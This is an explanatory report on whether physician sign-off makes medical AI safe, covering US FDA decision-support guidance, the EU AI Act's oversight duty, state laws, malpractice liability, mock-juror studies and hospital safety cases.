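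Emanuel and colleagues made the broader case in JAMA in August 2026, arguing that AI alone will probably soon outperform both physicians and physicians using AI at history-taking, diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing by guidelines and managing chronic disease. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they rely partly on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI and made them worse when the AI was better. They also cite a test in which ChatGPT o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, while physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases.

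Emanuel and colleagues dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Their citing the GPT-4 result is still somewhat defensible, because a newer model would probably beat doctors if an older one did, but might also win where an older one lost. A greater concern is that most of their evidence comes from written cases and simulations. Two of the four authors also have commercial interests in autonomous care.

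The second premise has more direct evidence. The physicians who edited guardrailed AMIE's notes made its diagnoses worse more often than better. The accuracy-after-review formula also implies that a reviewer has to catch a larger share of errors as an AI improves. But reviewers sometimes help. Clinicians removed most of the unsupported additions from children's discharge papers.

Review takes time, which matters even if reviewers never make an answer worse. For about 3% of the renewals that Doctronic's AI recommended, or one in 33, neither physician agreed. If each review took three minutes, which is only a guess, a physician would spend about 100 minutes to find one such renewal. That would be worthwhile if it prevented a serious bleed, but probably not if it delayed an allergy tablet.

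The conclusion is plausible for some tasks, but it doesn't follow for medicine in general, because the first two premises have to hold for the particular task, AI, and reviewers. Emanuel and colleagues themselves make an exception for radiology, where they think people and AI still work best together.

### Findings that somebody has to elicit

Written test cases already include key facts such as a fever, heroin use or coffee-ground vomit. In practice, a clinician has to get these facts from a patient who may be frightened, forgetful or embarrassed, so a high score on written cases is weak evidence that an AI would get them. Google's AI co-clinician, for example, missed more red flags than physicians did when it had to question simulated patients itself.

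This is a strong reply to evidence from written cases, but it may not remain a good reason to keep physicians in charge. Guardrailed AMIE asked more red-flag questions than the early-career doctors in its trial, and a newer version outscored experienced doctors on history-taking overall. If an AI interviews patients badly, it needs to interview them better or a physician needs to talk to them, and having a physician sign the AI's summary does not accomplish either.

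### Rare misses behind a good average

An AI can score higher on average than physicians and still be more dangerous. Suppose that in 10,000 cases the AI makes 300 errors and physicians make 600. If 30 of the AI's errors are fatal and only 10 of the physicians' are, the AI is wrong half as often but causes three times as many deaths.

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) found a worrying pattern of this kind in ChatGPT Health, a chatbot that OpenAI offers to consumers. They used 60 written cases to test its advice on how urgently people needed care. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but underrated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two when the patient needed to go to hospital immediately.

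The chatbot failed to recognise the danger even though the cases supplied the symptoms and it didn't have to ask about them. The study doesn't show how many of these errors a supervising physician would have caught. It also tested a general consumer product, whereas Doctronic's AI has a narrow task and a fixed list of drugs.

Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that such failures are expected because models learn from large populations, in which unusual cases are rare. They also warn that if AI handles the easy cases, clinicians will be left with the hardest ones and may lose skills they had practised on routine work. Their first point is a good reason to test an AI separately on unusual and dangerous cases, but a weaker reason to review every case, since the same unusual presentation may also mislead the reviewer.

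One compromise is to concentrate physicians' time where an error could do the most harm. Utah's proposed rules for blood thinners do this, with specific questions at each renewal and regular appointments with a physician. This requires identifying the risky cases in advance, which is easier with a list of drugs than with patients who describe new symptoms.

### Someone to answer for the decision

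Another objection is that patients need a person responsible for their care. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as answers. He said patients are at risk whenever clinical decisions lack appropriate physician oversight. The association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which implies that AI should assist physicians, not replace them.

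Accountability doesn't necessarily require a physician to review each case, because the law could hold the company responsible for its AI's decisions. Utah's pilot initially left Doctronic's liability unclear. The company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", although its AI was helping to issue prescriptions. In its memorandum, the state proposed deleting that clause, and according to the slides, Doctronic's terms have since changed to clarify liability. Patients would have someone to blame but little protection if a physician signed hundreds of renewals without time to examine them.

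Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes another loss that Mello has raised. Patients who renew a prescription without a visit miss a chance for preventive care, such as a vaccination or an overdue screening test. This is a good argument for regular appointments, but not for having a physician approve an AI's renewals from a queue without seeing the patient.

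The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, says AI should "complement, not supplant" physicians' judgement. In June, it urged Utah's medical board to oppose autonomous renewals "unless and until" independent evidence shows they are safe, effective and fair, with appropriate physician oversight still in place. It wants evaluators to examine whether the AI misses clinically significant problems, as well as how often physicians agree with it. This is the right test for Doctronic because its published results mostly measure agreement.

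Patients seem more open to AI than their clinicians assume. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a November Gallup poll in which over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if a clinician could review and override them. The poll gives some support to both sides. Someone who expects a clinician to check every decision would object to Utah's third phase, but someone who only wants the option of asking for a human might accept it.

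## Device and AI law: when the physician's review is a legal condition

Utah had to waive legal requirements before an AI could renew prescriptions. Most medical AI in the US needs no such waiver, and federal regulators never review the vast majority of it, according to the Harvard Gazette interview *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026). One reason is that US law exempts some software from medical-device rules if, among other conditions, a professional can check the basis of its advice. The European Union instead regulates the software and will require its makers to design it for human oversight, while Texas requires review by the clinician.

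### Four conditions for the US exemption

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and can require evidence that they are safe and effective before a company sells them. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions.

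| Condition | FDA's interpretation | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images or signals | Repeated measurements, such as a heart tracing, also rule it out | Measuring a suspicious spot on a scan |
| It works with medical information | Symptoms, test results, guidelines and other information from well-accepted sources | Using genetic variants with no established relevance |
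| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | It offers options and does not direct or replace the professional's judgement | Calculating an insulin dose for a patient |
| It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations | The professional has enough time and information not to rely mainly on the software | Ranking depression treatments without providing the full studies behind them |

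The reviewer doesn't have to be a physician. The FDA's definition of a health professional includes nurses, pharmacists and physiotherapists, among others.

For the independent-review condition, the FDA recommends that makers explain what the software is for, what information it needs, how they developed it and how well it performed in tests. It also recommends that the software show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. These flags could help catch omitted facts, but only those that the software's designers had listed as expected inputs.

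### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA published its current guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. It replaced the agency's stricter 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*.

| Issue | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Makes the software a device | Still makes it a device, but the FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
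| A risk score for a disease | Makes the software a device | The FDA will not enforce the rules for some scores, such as long-term heart risk |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail the recommendation and review conditions | Fail the review condition, though many of the FDA's examples still fail both |
| Automation bias | A reason to distrust single answers and urgent advice | A reason to consider how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is |
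| Explaining the method | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, with as much detail as the user needs |

In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), who write for a blog on FDA law, find it odd that the FDA didn't declare that software giving a single recommendation can meet the conditions. Declining to enforce the rules has the same effect for developers, but the FDA can reverse that policy later. The FDA will overlook a single recommendation only if the software meets every other condition, and software for urgent decisions fails the one on independent review. Which condition urgent software fails therefore affects whether it qualifies for the new leniency, although Gonzalez and Newberger think it makes no practical difference.

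The 2022 guidance warned that people are more likely to accept a single answer uncritically than a list of options. The 2026 version keeps the definition of automation bias but drops this warning. That may be reasonable, because a list isn't necessarily safer. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists accepted GPT-4's few wrong diagnoses more often when shown a list. But the FDA has relaxed its rule on single answers without asking makers to measure how often clinicians reject the wrong ones.

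### Applying the test to a sepsis alert

The FDA's guidance lists software that detects sepsis and sends an alarm as an example of a device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), who work at the FDA, explained in a March webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that such software gives a specific diagnosis and supports a time-critical decision. A nurse who has to start fluids immediately has little time to find out why the software raised the alarm.

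A sepsis score that appears in the patient's chart without an alarm is harder to classify. The FDA counts hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings as a pattern, which rules out the exemption, but it generally doesn't count routine vital signs from separate visits. Many hospital patients have their vital signs taken every few hours, which falls between the two.

It is also unclear how far ahead software must predict for a decision not to be urgent. The FDA treats predicting heart trouble within 24 hours as a device function, but will not enforce device rules for predicting death within 90 days of a lung transplant. Gonzalez and Newberger could not tell where the boundary lies. Sepsis develops over hours, so most sepsis scores would probably count as devices even without an alarm.

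The FDA hasn't necessarily reviewed every such tool in use. The guidance isn't legally binding, and according to the BMJ article on clinician oversight, hospitals often develop their own risk scores for emergency departments, and these scores are often unregulated.

### Applying the test to a language model with citations

Suppose a physician types the symptoms, temperature and blood results of the man with back pain into a language model, and it returns a probable diagnosis of muscle strain and cites a clinical guideline. Typed information like this meets the condition about images and signals. If the physician also uploaded a scan for the model to interpret, the software would be a device.

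The condition about medical information is less clear. The guideline is an accepted source, but the model's answer also depends on its training text, much of which nobody has checked. The FDA mentions AI only as one of several methods a maker might have to describe, and the law firm Frier Levitt notes that the guidance doesn't directly address medical chatbots. A maker therefore can't be sure that citing good sources is enough.

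A list of possible diagnoses would meet the recommendation condition. A single diagnosis would not, but the FDA will overlook this if the alternatives are "highly improbable". The FDA doesn't explain who decides this for each patient. If the software decides, it is most likely to offer muscle strain alone when it has missed the signs of an infection, so the exception would cover some of its most dangerous mistakes.

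The rule on urgency is also hard to apply to back pain. The FDA will not enforce device rules for software that recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain, but it will enforce them for software that does so for acute back pain from an injury or another emergency. The man's pain began ten days ago without an injury. It is an emergency if he has an abscess and probably isn't if he has strained a muscle, and the physician is consulting the software to find out which he has. The FDA judges software by its intended use, so a maker could label it for non-urgent cases only, but neither the maker nor the physician can always tell in advance which cases are non-urgent.

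Citations would help software meet the independent-review condition. In an FDA example, qualifying software ranks cancer drugs, provides the full studies, summarises the strength of each and identifies those that best match the patient. A language model that links to its sources could do much of this, but citations can't show how it got from the patient's symptoms to its diagnosis. The FDA says that understanding this step helps a clinician, but doesn't clearly require it.

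Citations can also make physicians review AI output less critically. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians often gave up a correct answer when they thought a cited passage supported the AI's wrong one. Citations that help software qualify for the exemption may therefore make its errors harder to catch.

A text-only model that offers physicians several options for non-urgent cases, with sources they can check, probably qualifies for the exemption, but not if it advises patients directly. Software whose output a physician signs off on afterward is harder to classify. Guardrailed AMIE, for example, questions the patient but sends its diagnosis only to a physician, and the FDA's examples don't settle whether such software is for the patient or the professional.

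### The EU's human-oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems (usually the companies that develop them) to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the user to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

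The person in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely

Article 14 also requires that the overseer be able to remain aware of automation bias, the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. Awareness is a weak safeguard if the provider supplies nothing else. The Pakistani physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course still did much worse with flawed advice than with sound advice.

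Under Article 26, a hospital that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't specify how much time these people need, although "support" could reasonably include time.

None of this requires a clinician to approve every output. Article 14 requires two people to verify results only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database. A system that cleared normal mammograms by itself could perhaps comply if staff could monitor and override it, although device law and screening guidelines might still prevent its use.

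The Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. Under EU device rules, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs that assessment. The Act separately classes emergency triage systems as high-risk. A general chatbot would probably not count as high-risk just because a doctor asks it about a patient, if its provider never intended it for medical use.

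As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply to any of these systems. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, and its changes were in force by late July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the old and new dates:

| System | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems on the Act's high-risk list, which includes emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
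| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A triage tool that is also a medical device seems to belong in both rows, and it isn't clear which date applies. The amendments also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", but this should matter less for software that is itself the medical device.

The European Parliament says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary technical standards and support are ready. Those standards could make "effective" oversight measurable, for example by requiring tests with deliberate errors. Older systems may be exempt from the duty for much longer, because the Act generally covers systems already on the market before the rules apply only if their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarified the scope of this grace period. EU medical-device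 law continues to apply in the meantime.

### Texas and other states

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, makes review a condition of using AI for diagnosis. Practitioners may use AI this way, including to recommend treatment based on a patient's record, if they act within the scope of their licence and no other law forbids that use. They must also review "all records created with artificial intelligence" in a way "consistent with medical records standards developed by the Texas Medical Board". They must tell patients that they use AI for this purpose.

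Under an earlier, more demanding version, practitioners would have had to review the records "to ensure that the data is accurate and properly managed", according to a Texas Legislature analysis. A House amendment added the reference to medical records standards. Under the final wording, a doctor's duty depends on what the board's standards require. A doctor might comply by checking that an AI-written note is complete and correctly signed, without questioning the diagnosis. It is also unclear whether the duty covers a suggestion that the doctor reads on a screen but never saves in a record.

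The state's attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each negligent violation, $25,000 for each knowing or intentional one, and $250,000 if someone knowingly used protected health information for financial gain. After three violations, a licensing agency can suspend or revoke a licence. But a regulator would find it much easier to prove that a doctor never opened a record than that the doctor read it without thinking.

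Other states require review for narrower purposes. In California, clinics must label AI-written messages about a patient's clinical information unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed them. Illinois bars therapists from letting AI produce treatment plans without their review and approval, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

### Possible review and effective review

The main objection to these rules is that they depend on whether a clinician can review the AI, or has done so, and seldom on whether the review catches errors. In experiments, clinicians caught most AI errors of some kinds and few of others. Software whose errors they seldom catch could still qualify for the US exemption, because the statutory test is what the maker intends the software to make possible. The FDA comes closest to requiring evidence in its remark that some developers "may need to perform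 usability testing".

The FDA can reasonably reply that Congress chose the test, though this does not justify the law itself. When the agency interpreted the conditions strictly in 2022, critics including the current chair of the Senate's health committee argued that it had added requirements without a clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

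Cost is another argument for the exemption. According to the Harvard Gazette interview, putting all medical AI through the FDA's process for drugs or devices would often be prohibitively expensive. Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, defends a broad exemption in AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*. He worries that strict rules would discourage companies from building AI into patient records, where it could combine many kinds of data and produce new insights.

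These are good reasons not to demand a large clinical trial for every product. But testing whether clinicians catch errors would cost a maker much less. A test as small as the Pakistani trials of wrong AI advice would give a rough catch rate and could reveal a design that misleads most of its users.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) raises a different objection, that the FDA's concern about automation bias rests on a single paper from 2004. The guidance does cite only one paper on the subject, from an aerospace conference, so the criticism of its references is fair. But experiments with doctors now provide much better evidence of automation bias.

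The FDA excludes urgent decisions because a clinician is unlikely to have enough time to check the software's reasoning. This is the one respect in which the agency considers whether review can work, and the exclusion does not account for the clinician's workload. A doctor with ten minutes per patient may have no more time to read three cited studies about a cholesterol drug than a nurse has to question a sepsis alarm.

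### How responsibility reaches the clinician

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that the FDA and other central bodies can check some things, hospitals must check whether a system works locally, and much of the remaining responsibility falls on the clinician in the room.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises why he thinks this fails. Central review can miss local problems. One algorithm for detecting pneumonia worked well at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise features of that hospital's surroundings. Hospitals could test for this, but many smaller ones lack the staff and expertise, so they rely on their clinicians. The clinicians are often short of time, know little about how AI fails, and tend to trust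 it.

The exemption gives this arrangement legal force for the software it covers. Because a clinician can review the software, the FDA doesn't, but no federal rule ensures that the clinician has time to do so. In *An Incidental Standard for Medical AI*, Price (2026) adds that the guidance has become a kind of design standard because it describes in detail how people and AI should interact. Companies that want to avoid FDA review have a reason to build products that fit this description, even if another design would be safer.

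FDA-reviewed software may also leave a lot for clinicians to catch. In *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, Price (2026) reports that the agency had authorised more than 1,350 AI-enabled devices by January 2026, but calls its initial review "not particularly searching". Of the 903 devices authorised by August 2024, fewer than a third came with separate performance results for men and women, and under a quarter with results by age. Without those figures, a doctor would struggle to know which patients need a more careful check.

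Price told Michigan Law that policymakers should decide what they want the person in the loop to do, since explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from checking its accuracy. He also thinks some AI should work without a clinician. If a tool can do an ophthalmologist's job but needs an ophthalmologist to check every answer, it does little for places without one. In the long run, he wants the FDA to evaluate AI with minimal help from clinicians, and experts to audit random samples of its work after it goes on sale.

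Testing AI alone would help regulators understand what happens when a clinician's review fails, but it would not be enough for systems that people still use and supervise. Price cites a study of problems with AI devices reported to the FDA. Most reports concerned technical faults, but problems with human use or workflow were four times as likely to harm patients. Testing the software by itself would miss many of these use or workflow problems, so regulators would also need to test it with the clinicians who will use it.

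## Who answers for a missed warning sign, and how hospitals check the oversight

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to interview patients and draft their notes, and a physician signs each note before any advice goes out. A man types that his back has hurt for ten days. The AI asks about injuries, numbness and fever, and he truthfully answers no to each. It never asks whether he injects drugs, which he does. The physician spends two minutes on the note, agrees with its diagnosis of a strained muscle, and signs. Six days later the man can't move his legs, and a scan shows an abscess pressing on his spinal cord.

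After a missed warning sign, a medical board could discipline the physician, and a court could order the physician, the hospital or the AI's developer to pay the patient. Neither process would measure how often the hospital's physicians overlook such signs, so the hospital has to measure that itself.

### What medical boards expect of the physician

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the boards that license US physicians. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) states that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any harm. Physicians who follow an AI's recommendation should be able to explain why, and those who depart from it should document their reasons. Following the AI without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does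 well. If an algorithm is too complex for anyone to explain step by step, the physician should still offer a reasonable interpretation of its output.

The man's physician could probably meet most of these requirements. Ten days of pain without injury, fever or numbness is a fair reason to suspect a strain, and every statement in the note is true. The policy mainly covers how physicians handle what an AI produces, and is less helpful about what the AI leaves out.

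The policy also asks hospitals to train physicians and give them reports on each tool's performance, and asks for tools that boards can audit. But medical boards can discipline only the people they license, which partly explains why the policy emphasizes the physician. That emphasis doesn't show that the physician is most at fault. The policy is nonbinding, according to JD Supra, although the boards behind it have power over physicians' licences. In December 2026, Landi (2026) reported in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* that the FSMB wanted tighter accountability for AI tools that deliver medical services themselves. State boards would have to adopt those recommendations before they took effect.

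Ashoo objects that the 2024 rule assumes physicians can verify an AI's output. He divides verification into checking that the cited sources exist and support the claim, that the AI interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows and suits the patient. The first check is easy, but few physicians have time for the last, and a physician who did all three would redo much of the work the AI was supposed to save. Even all three would not have helped the man with back pain, because his physician had to think of a question that was missing from the note and contact him to ask it.

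Holding physicians responsible for the notes they sign gives them a reason to slow down or refuse to sign, and drug use is a well-known thing to ask about when a patient has back pain. The objection to holding them responsible is strongest when they choose neither the tool nor the pace. If a hospital has physicians sign a note every two minutes, or 30 an hour, disciplining one of them does little to protect the next patient.

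Clinicians may not expect to carry this responsibility alone. Mingels and Penders (2026) re-analysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Participants largely left accountability to institutions, while the clinicians reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with AI errors.

### What the patient would have to prove

To win a malpractice case in the US, a patient generally has to show that the physician fell below the standard of care and that this failure caused the harm. The standard is roughly what a reasonably competent physician in the same field would have done in the same circumstances. A wrong diagnosis alone isn't malpractice, because a careful physician might have made it too.

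It is hard to decide here what the circumstances were. A physician who interviews a patient with back pain should arguably ask about injected drugs, but it is less clear what a competent physician does when reviewing someone else's interview. Courts often consider what physicians customarily do, so if two-minute sign-offs became normal, patients could find it harder to show that one was negligent.

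The man would also have to persuade a jury that the missing question made a difference. That means showing that he would have admitted to injecting drugs if asked, that a physician would then have ordered a scan, and that treatment would have come in time to save his legs. The physician's lawyer might argue that the man would have lied about his drug use.

The hospital would usually share liability for an employed physician's negligence, and it could also be at fault itself. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* gives examples of such fault, including deploying untested tools, failing to train staff and providing too little oversight. If managers set the two-minute pace, the man's best claim may be against the hospital.

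Developers can also be liable if their system is flawed. The man's case against the developer would be much stronger if the developer knew from its own tests that the AI often skipped questions about drugs and had not told the hospital. The developer would probably reply that it sold a drafting tool and relied on physicians to check the drafts. The hospital could make a similar argument, and both could use the physician's signature to shift blame to the physician.

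There is no settled way to divide the blame. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* concludes that existing frameworks don't clearly define what level of review is meaningful or who is accountable when AI contributes to harm. The American Medical Association published its own proposal for dividing responsibility in October, according to Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*

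### How mock jurors judged radiologists

Researchers led by a team at Brown University asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in invented lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. Each participant read one of five versions, which differed in what an AI had found and whether they gave the AI's error rate. The table shows the results for the brain bleed, using figures from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

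| What the jurors read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.3% |
| It also missed the bleed | About 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and some of its all-clears are wrong (with the rate) | About 33% |
| It flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| It flagged the bleed, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

Radiologists fared worse when they had overruled an AI that was right. The penalty was 17 points, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way. That margin assumes the 652 people who judged this case were split evenly, with about 130 per version.

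Telling jurors about false alarms removed the penalty, which is slightly odd. If half of the flags are false, the other half are real brain bleeds, so a careful radiologist should take every flag seriously. The jurors seem to have concluded that the AI was unreliable and that the radiologist could reasonably ignore it.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a later study by much of the same team, varied how the radiologist read the scan. The study asked 282 people to judge a radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI flag, after which the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had first read it without the AI.

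The missed bleed and the injury were the same in both versions, so jurors were responding to how diligent the physician seemed. Physicians may therefore have a legal reason to record their own opinion first, even though trials have found little evidence that this helps them catch errors. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

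The case of the man with back pain resembles those in which the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed. Jurors split about evenly on those cases, which is not clearly different from how they split when no AI was used. His physician might do worse with a jury, because the radiologist in the experiment had at least looked at the whole scan, and signing off in two minutes doesn't suggest diligence. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, so these percentages don't predict a verdict well.

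Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an earlier experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged physicians who accepted or rejected AI advice. The results suggest that physicians who follow an AI in giving a nonstandard treatment are probably safer from liability than many people, including physicians, assume. If following an AI lowers the risk of a lawsuit and rejecting its correct advice raises it, the law could encourage automation bias.

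### Utah's attempt to define a real review

Utah officials published a draft law in November 2026 that would make the quality of the review legally important. They describe it as "not set in stone", and it has no bill number yet. Nonalgorithmic explains that a review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluated the specific output for the specific patient before it reached them, with authority to change or reject it. None of the following would be enough:

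- checking a sample of outputs
- reviewing an output once the patient already has it
- making sure merely that the software worked or that no field on a form is blank
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- review by a clinician with too many outputs, too little time or too little information

A two-minute sign-off could well fail the last test. The hospital's AI would then count as an autonomous system, which could operate only under a special agreement with the state. Under the draft, whoever controls a system that acts before a clinician's review counts as a healthcare provider, so patients can sue them for malpractice. A patient could recover full damages from any one controller. A hospital that did too little review might therefore take on more liability.

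Under the draft, courts would presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong output had met the standard of care if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could overturn this presumption by proving that a reasonable provider would have noticed the error.

When a question was never asked, the outcome might depend on what the physician's screen showed. If it showed only a summary, the error was hard to detect, and the presumption protecting the physician would be fairly strong. If the full transcript was one click away, the patient's lawyer could argue that the physician should have read it. This would give physicians a perverse reason to prefer less information, but hospitals and developers would have a reason to provide more, because the presumption doesn't protect them from liability for how they choose, configure or monitor a system.

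### Four conditions, applied to the two-minute signature

In a 2026 commentary, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, from Duke and the Dutch medical centre Erasmus MC, argue that meaningful oversight requires knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene. According to Duke Health, they want hospitals to build these in from a system's purchase to its retirement, instead of relying on individual vigilance.

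The man's physician needed to know that this AI sometimes skips questions about drugs. A general course on AI would not teach that, so the hospital would have to get test results for each type of question. Such information may become harder to get. Nonalgorithmic reports that from 28 December 2026, a federal rule will no longer require certified record systems to disclose how predictive tools work and perform, although Utah's draft would require hospitals to obtain this information before using the tools.

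A physician reading at an ordinary speed can read about 500 words in two minutes. That is enough for a short note, but probably not for the transcript in which the gap would be visible. Authority means that the physician can refuse to sign without a manager complaining about the delay. The ability to intervene could be as simple as a button that reopens the interview, or a phone number and five spare minutes, which AMIE's overseers also wanted.

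These four conditions seem necessary, but they don't guarantee that a physician will catch errors. The physicians in the first Pakistani trial had training, time and complete freedom to reject the AI's advice, and flawed advice still misled many of them. A hospital that meets all four still has to find out how many errors get through.

Abulibdeh (2026) is more pessimistic and argues in *Who's really in the loop?* that human oversight works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection, partly because clinicians cannot properly question AI output. This fairly describes sign-offs done in two minutes, but it is too sweeping for oversight in general, since clinicians removed most of the unsupported additions from children's discharge papers.

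### Five levels of autonomy and a safety case

Liu and Liu propose that a hospital decide how much authority an AI has for each task and record the evidence for that decision. The table applies their five levels of authority to back pain.

| Level | What the AI may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Provide information | Display a guideline on when to scan a painful back |
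| A1: advisory decision support | Advise on a patient | Suggest muscle strain as the likeliest diagnosis |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepare an action that a clinician must authorise | Draft an order for a scan |
| A3: bounded delegated action | Act within limits, without approval in each case | Order a scan whenever a patient reports back pain and fever |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manage care and adapt its own approach | Change tests and treatment over several weeks |

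The man's note was formally at A2, because the AI prepared a diagnosis and advice, which a physician authorised before release. But Liu and Liu require this authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. The signature was explicit and specific to this patient, but a physician who didn't know that the AI had skipped a standard question was not well informed, so in practice the arrangement was close to A3.

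The interview may also belong at A3, because Liu and Liu classify each task and action separately, and the AI chose its questions and ended the conversation without anyone's approval. Its decision to stop asking questions led to the man's injury, which is a reason to classify the interview even if asking questions isn't considered a clinical action. A hospital that classifies only the signed note may overlook the step where the AI had the most freedom.

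Liu and Liu propose that the hospital write a scope of practice for the software, much as hospitals do for staff, stating what it may do and under what conditions. For back pain, this could list the questions the AI must ask and forbid it to end the interview until the patient has answered or declined each one. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that human oversight is most meaningful before a serious or irreversible action, not as a nominal final review. This is a reason to add a check before the interview ends, when a nurse could look at any unanswered questions while the patient is still online.

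The hospital would also write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Suppose 200 of its 10,000 back-pain patients each year have a warning sign that calls for a scan. Suppose also that tests show the AI fails to uncover 10% of these signs, or 20 a year, and that physicians who spend six minutes on each note catch half of these misses. Ten patients a year would then go home with an undiscovered warning sign. The hospital would have to explain why this is acceptable, perhaps by showing that its doctors missed more before they used the AI.

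If a staff shortage then cuts the review to two minutes and physicians notice only one gap in ten, the number rises from 10 to 18. The evidence no longer applies, even though the software hasn't changed. The safety case therefore has to cover one specific deployment, so a developer can't just give every customer the same document. Liu and Liu propose that hospitals withhold, downgrade or suspend an AI's authority when the supporting conditions fail. For example, the hospital could stop using the AI's drafts whenever the typical review falls below five minutes.

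Utah's draft law would require part of this. Hospitals would have to record which version of each tool they run, the tool's class, which patients it is used for, who may act on its output, who is told about failures and who is legally responsible.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the organisation writing it usually wants to use the system, so somebody independent should look for flaws in the case. Liu and Liu acknowledge that their worked examples don't establish that any delegated action is safe. They want independent researchers to test whether different people assign the same levels, how much work the scheme creates and whether it affects care.

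### What a hospital can measure

A hospital that keeps the AI's original drafts can compare them with the signed records. The comparison shows what physicians changed and, if an expert judges the changes, whether they improved the note. The discharge-paper trial found its uncorrected errors this way. But for the man with back pain, the comparison would show nothing wrong, because neither the draft nor the signed note mentioned drugs. To catch that omission, the hospital would also need to compare the transcript with a list of questions to ask for each complaint.

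Override rates, meaning how often physicians reject or change the AI's output, take less work to collect because software can count them automatically, but they are hard to interpret. Suppose physicians override 5% of an AI's answers. If the AI is right 95% of the time and physicians correct every error, all the final answers are correct. But if the AI is right 90% of the time and physicians override 5% of its answers at random, they will on average correct 0.5 errors and make 4.5 right answers wrong in every 100, so only 86% of the final answers are correct.

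For the same reason, meeting a minimum agreement rate, such as the one Utah set for Legion Health's AI, doesn't show whether the AI is good or the physicians are inattentive. Override rates are more useful as an alarm. If one physician never overrides anything, or the rate halves after a software update, someone should investigate.

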